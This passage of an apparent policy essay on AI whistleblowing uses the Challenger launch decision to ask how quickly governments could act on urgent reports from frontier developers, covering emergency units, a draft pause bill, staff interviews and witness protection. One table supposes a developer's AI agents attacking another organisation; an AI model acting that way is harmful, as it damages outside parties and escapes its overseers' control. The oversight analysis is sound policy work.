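They also needed better evidence. Their case relied on flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also examined the undamaged flights, and found heat damage on all four flights whose seals had been at 63°F or below but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. NASA already had those records, so an independent expert with access to them could probably have made the comparison that evening.

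A developer's managers could overrule engineers in the same way the night before a training run, and no outside official would have to know.

### Who could answer within hours

A report needs an answer within hours if serious, irreversible harm could happen before an ordinary review begins. A false statement in last quarter's safety report can usually wait a few weeks. The table gives some examples of urgent cases.

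| Urgent report | Useful first step | Who could take it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's agents are attacking another organisation | Warn the target and get the developer to stop the agents | CISA could warn the target, but only the developer can quickly stop the agents |
| Someone is copying a model's weights | Block the transfer and preserve the logs | The developer, with help from the FBI |
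| A company will publish a model's weights tomorrow, although some of its scientists doubt the safeguards | Delay publication while experts hear both sides | Only the developer; no agency appears to have a power designed for this |

The company can nearly always act fastest, so the employee should normally call its security team first unless that team is part of the problem. If the team does nothing, she needs an official who will understand the call. Wasil and colleagues propose an AI emergency unit that would coordinate government departments and alert national security advisers. They also want written plans specifying which events should trigger a response, as well as regular drills. Drills would be cheap and could reveal in advance that a message will sit in a routine inbox, as OpenAI's notice to Australia did.

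California's Office of Emergency Services already receives companies' urgent incident reports and runs a 24-hour warning centre for other disasters. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, it has no clear power to make a developer change its behaviour. The office could pass on a warning and ask the company to stop. The company might well agree, but it could refuse.

A federal power to stop a training run might still be too slow. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would personally have to approve a detailed case and take it to a federal court in Washington. The government would have to show how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and that no milder measure would work. Any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case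 again.

Wiblin, who wants more outside pressure on AI companies, thinks the bill would make it extremely hard to stop a dangerous project. Requiring court approval protects companies from an official who panics or has a political motive. But Challenger's engineers had about 12 hours, and a government lawyer could hardly have prepared a court case overnight. Congress could instead let an agency order a pause of a few days on its own, and require court approval for anything longer.

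Acting quickly also makes the source easier to identify. If an engineer calls at noon and an official questions her company at two o'clock, managers know that someone spoke very recently. The official also can't wait for more people to learn the facts. To hide the reason for the questions, the official could ask every frontier developer the same thing that afternoon, for example whether monitoring is on for all current training runs. This would be feasible for an authority that had five companies to question rather than thousands.

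### Where small numbers help

Because there are so few frontier developers, a government can know all of them and who is responsible for security at each. It can agree with each company in advance on which logs the company will preserve and whom to call at night. An AI authority could also give each developer a dedicated team of officials who know its models, whereas the SEC has to sort tips about thousands of companies.

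It can also hear from a large share of the people who matter most. Baker and colleagues counted the "core contributors" to each model as well as all named contributors. The table shows how long it would take to interview all the core contributors at 20 people a month.

| Model | Core contributors | Monthly rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 5 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 12 |
| Gemini | 712 | 36 |

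The companies define core contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out other people who could notice a problem, such as data-centre staff. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so today's teams may be much larger or more automated. Even so, officials could interview most of the central people on some projects within a year. A team as large as Gemini's would take three years, and the last interviews would be about a very different model, so officials would need more interviewers.

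Companies in a small field also find it harder to hide the people who know most. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a company's staff list against research publications and social media, and asking whether the number of people in each role is plausible. An authority could offer every departing researcher a private interview. Because everyone would get the offer, accepting it would be only weak evidence that a person had a complaint.

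The government may also have enough influence over a single company to protect a witness. After McDonald and Boisjoly told the Challenger commission about the argument, Thiokol moved both to lesser roles. Members of Congress threatened the company's NASA contracts, and Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly left the company and never returned to rocket work. Frontier developers also sell to governments, and governments could require them to protect witnesses as a condition of those contracts. However, a government that depends on a developer's models may hesitate to cancel its contract.
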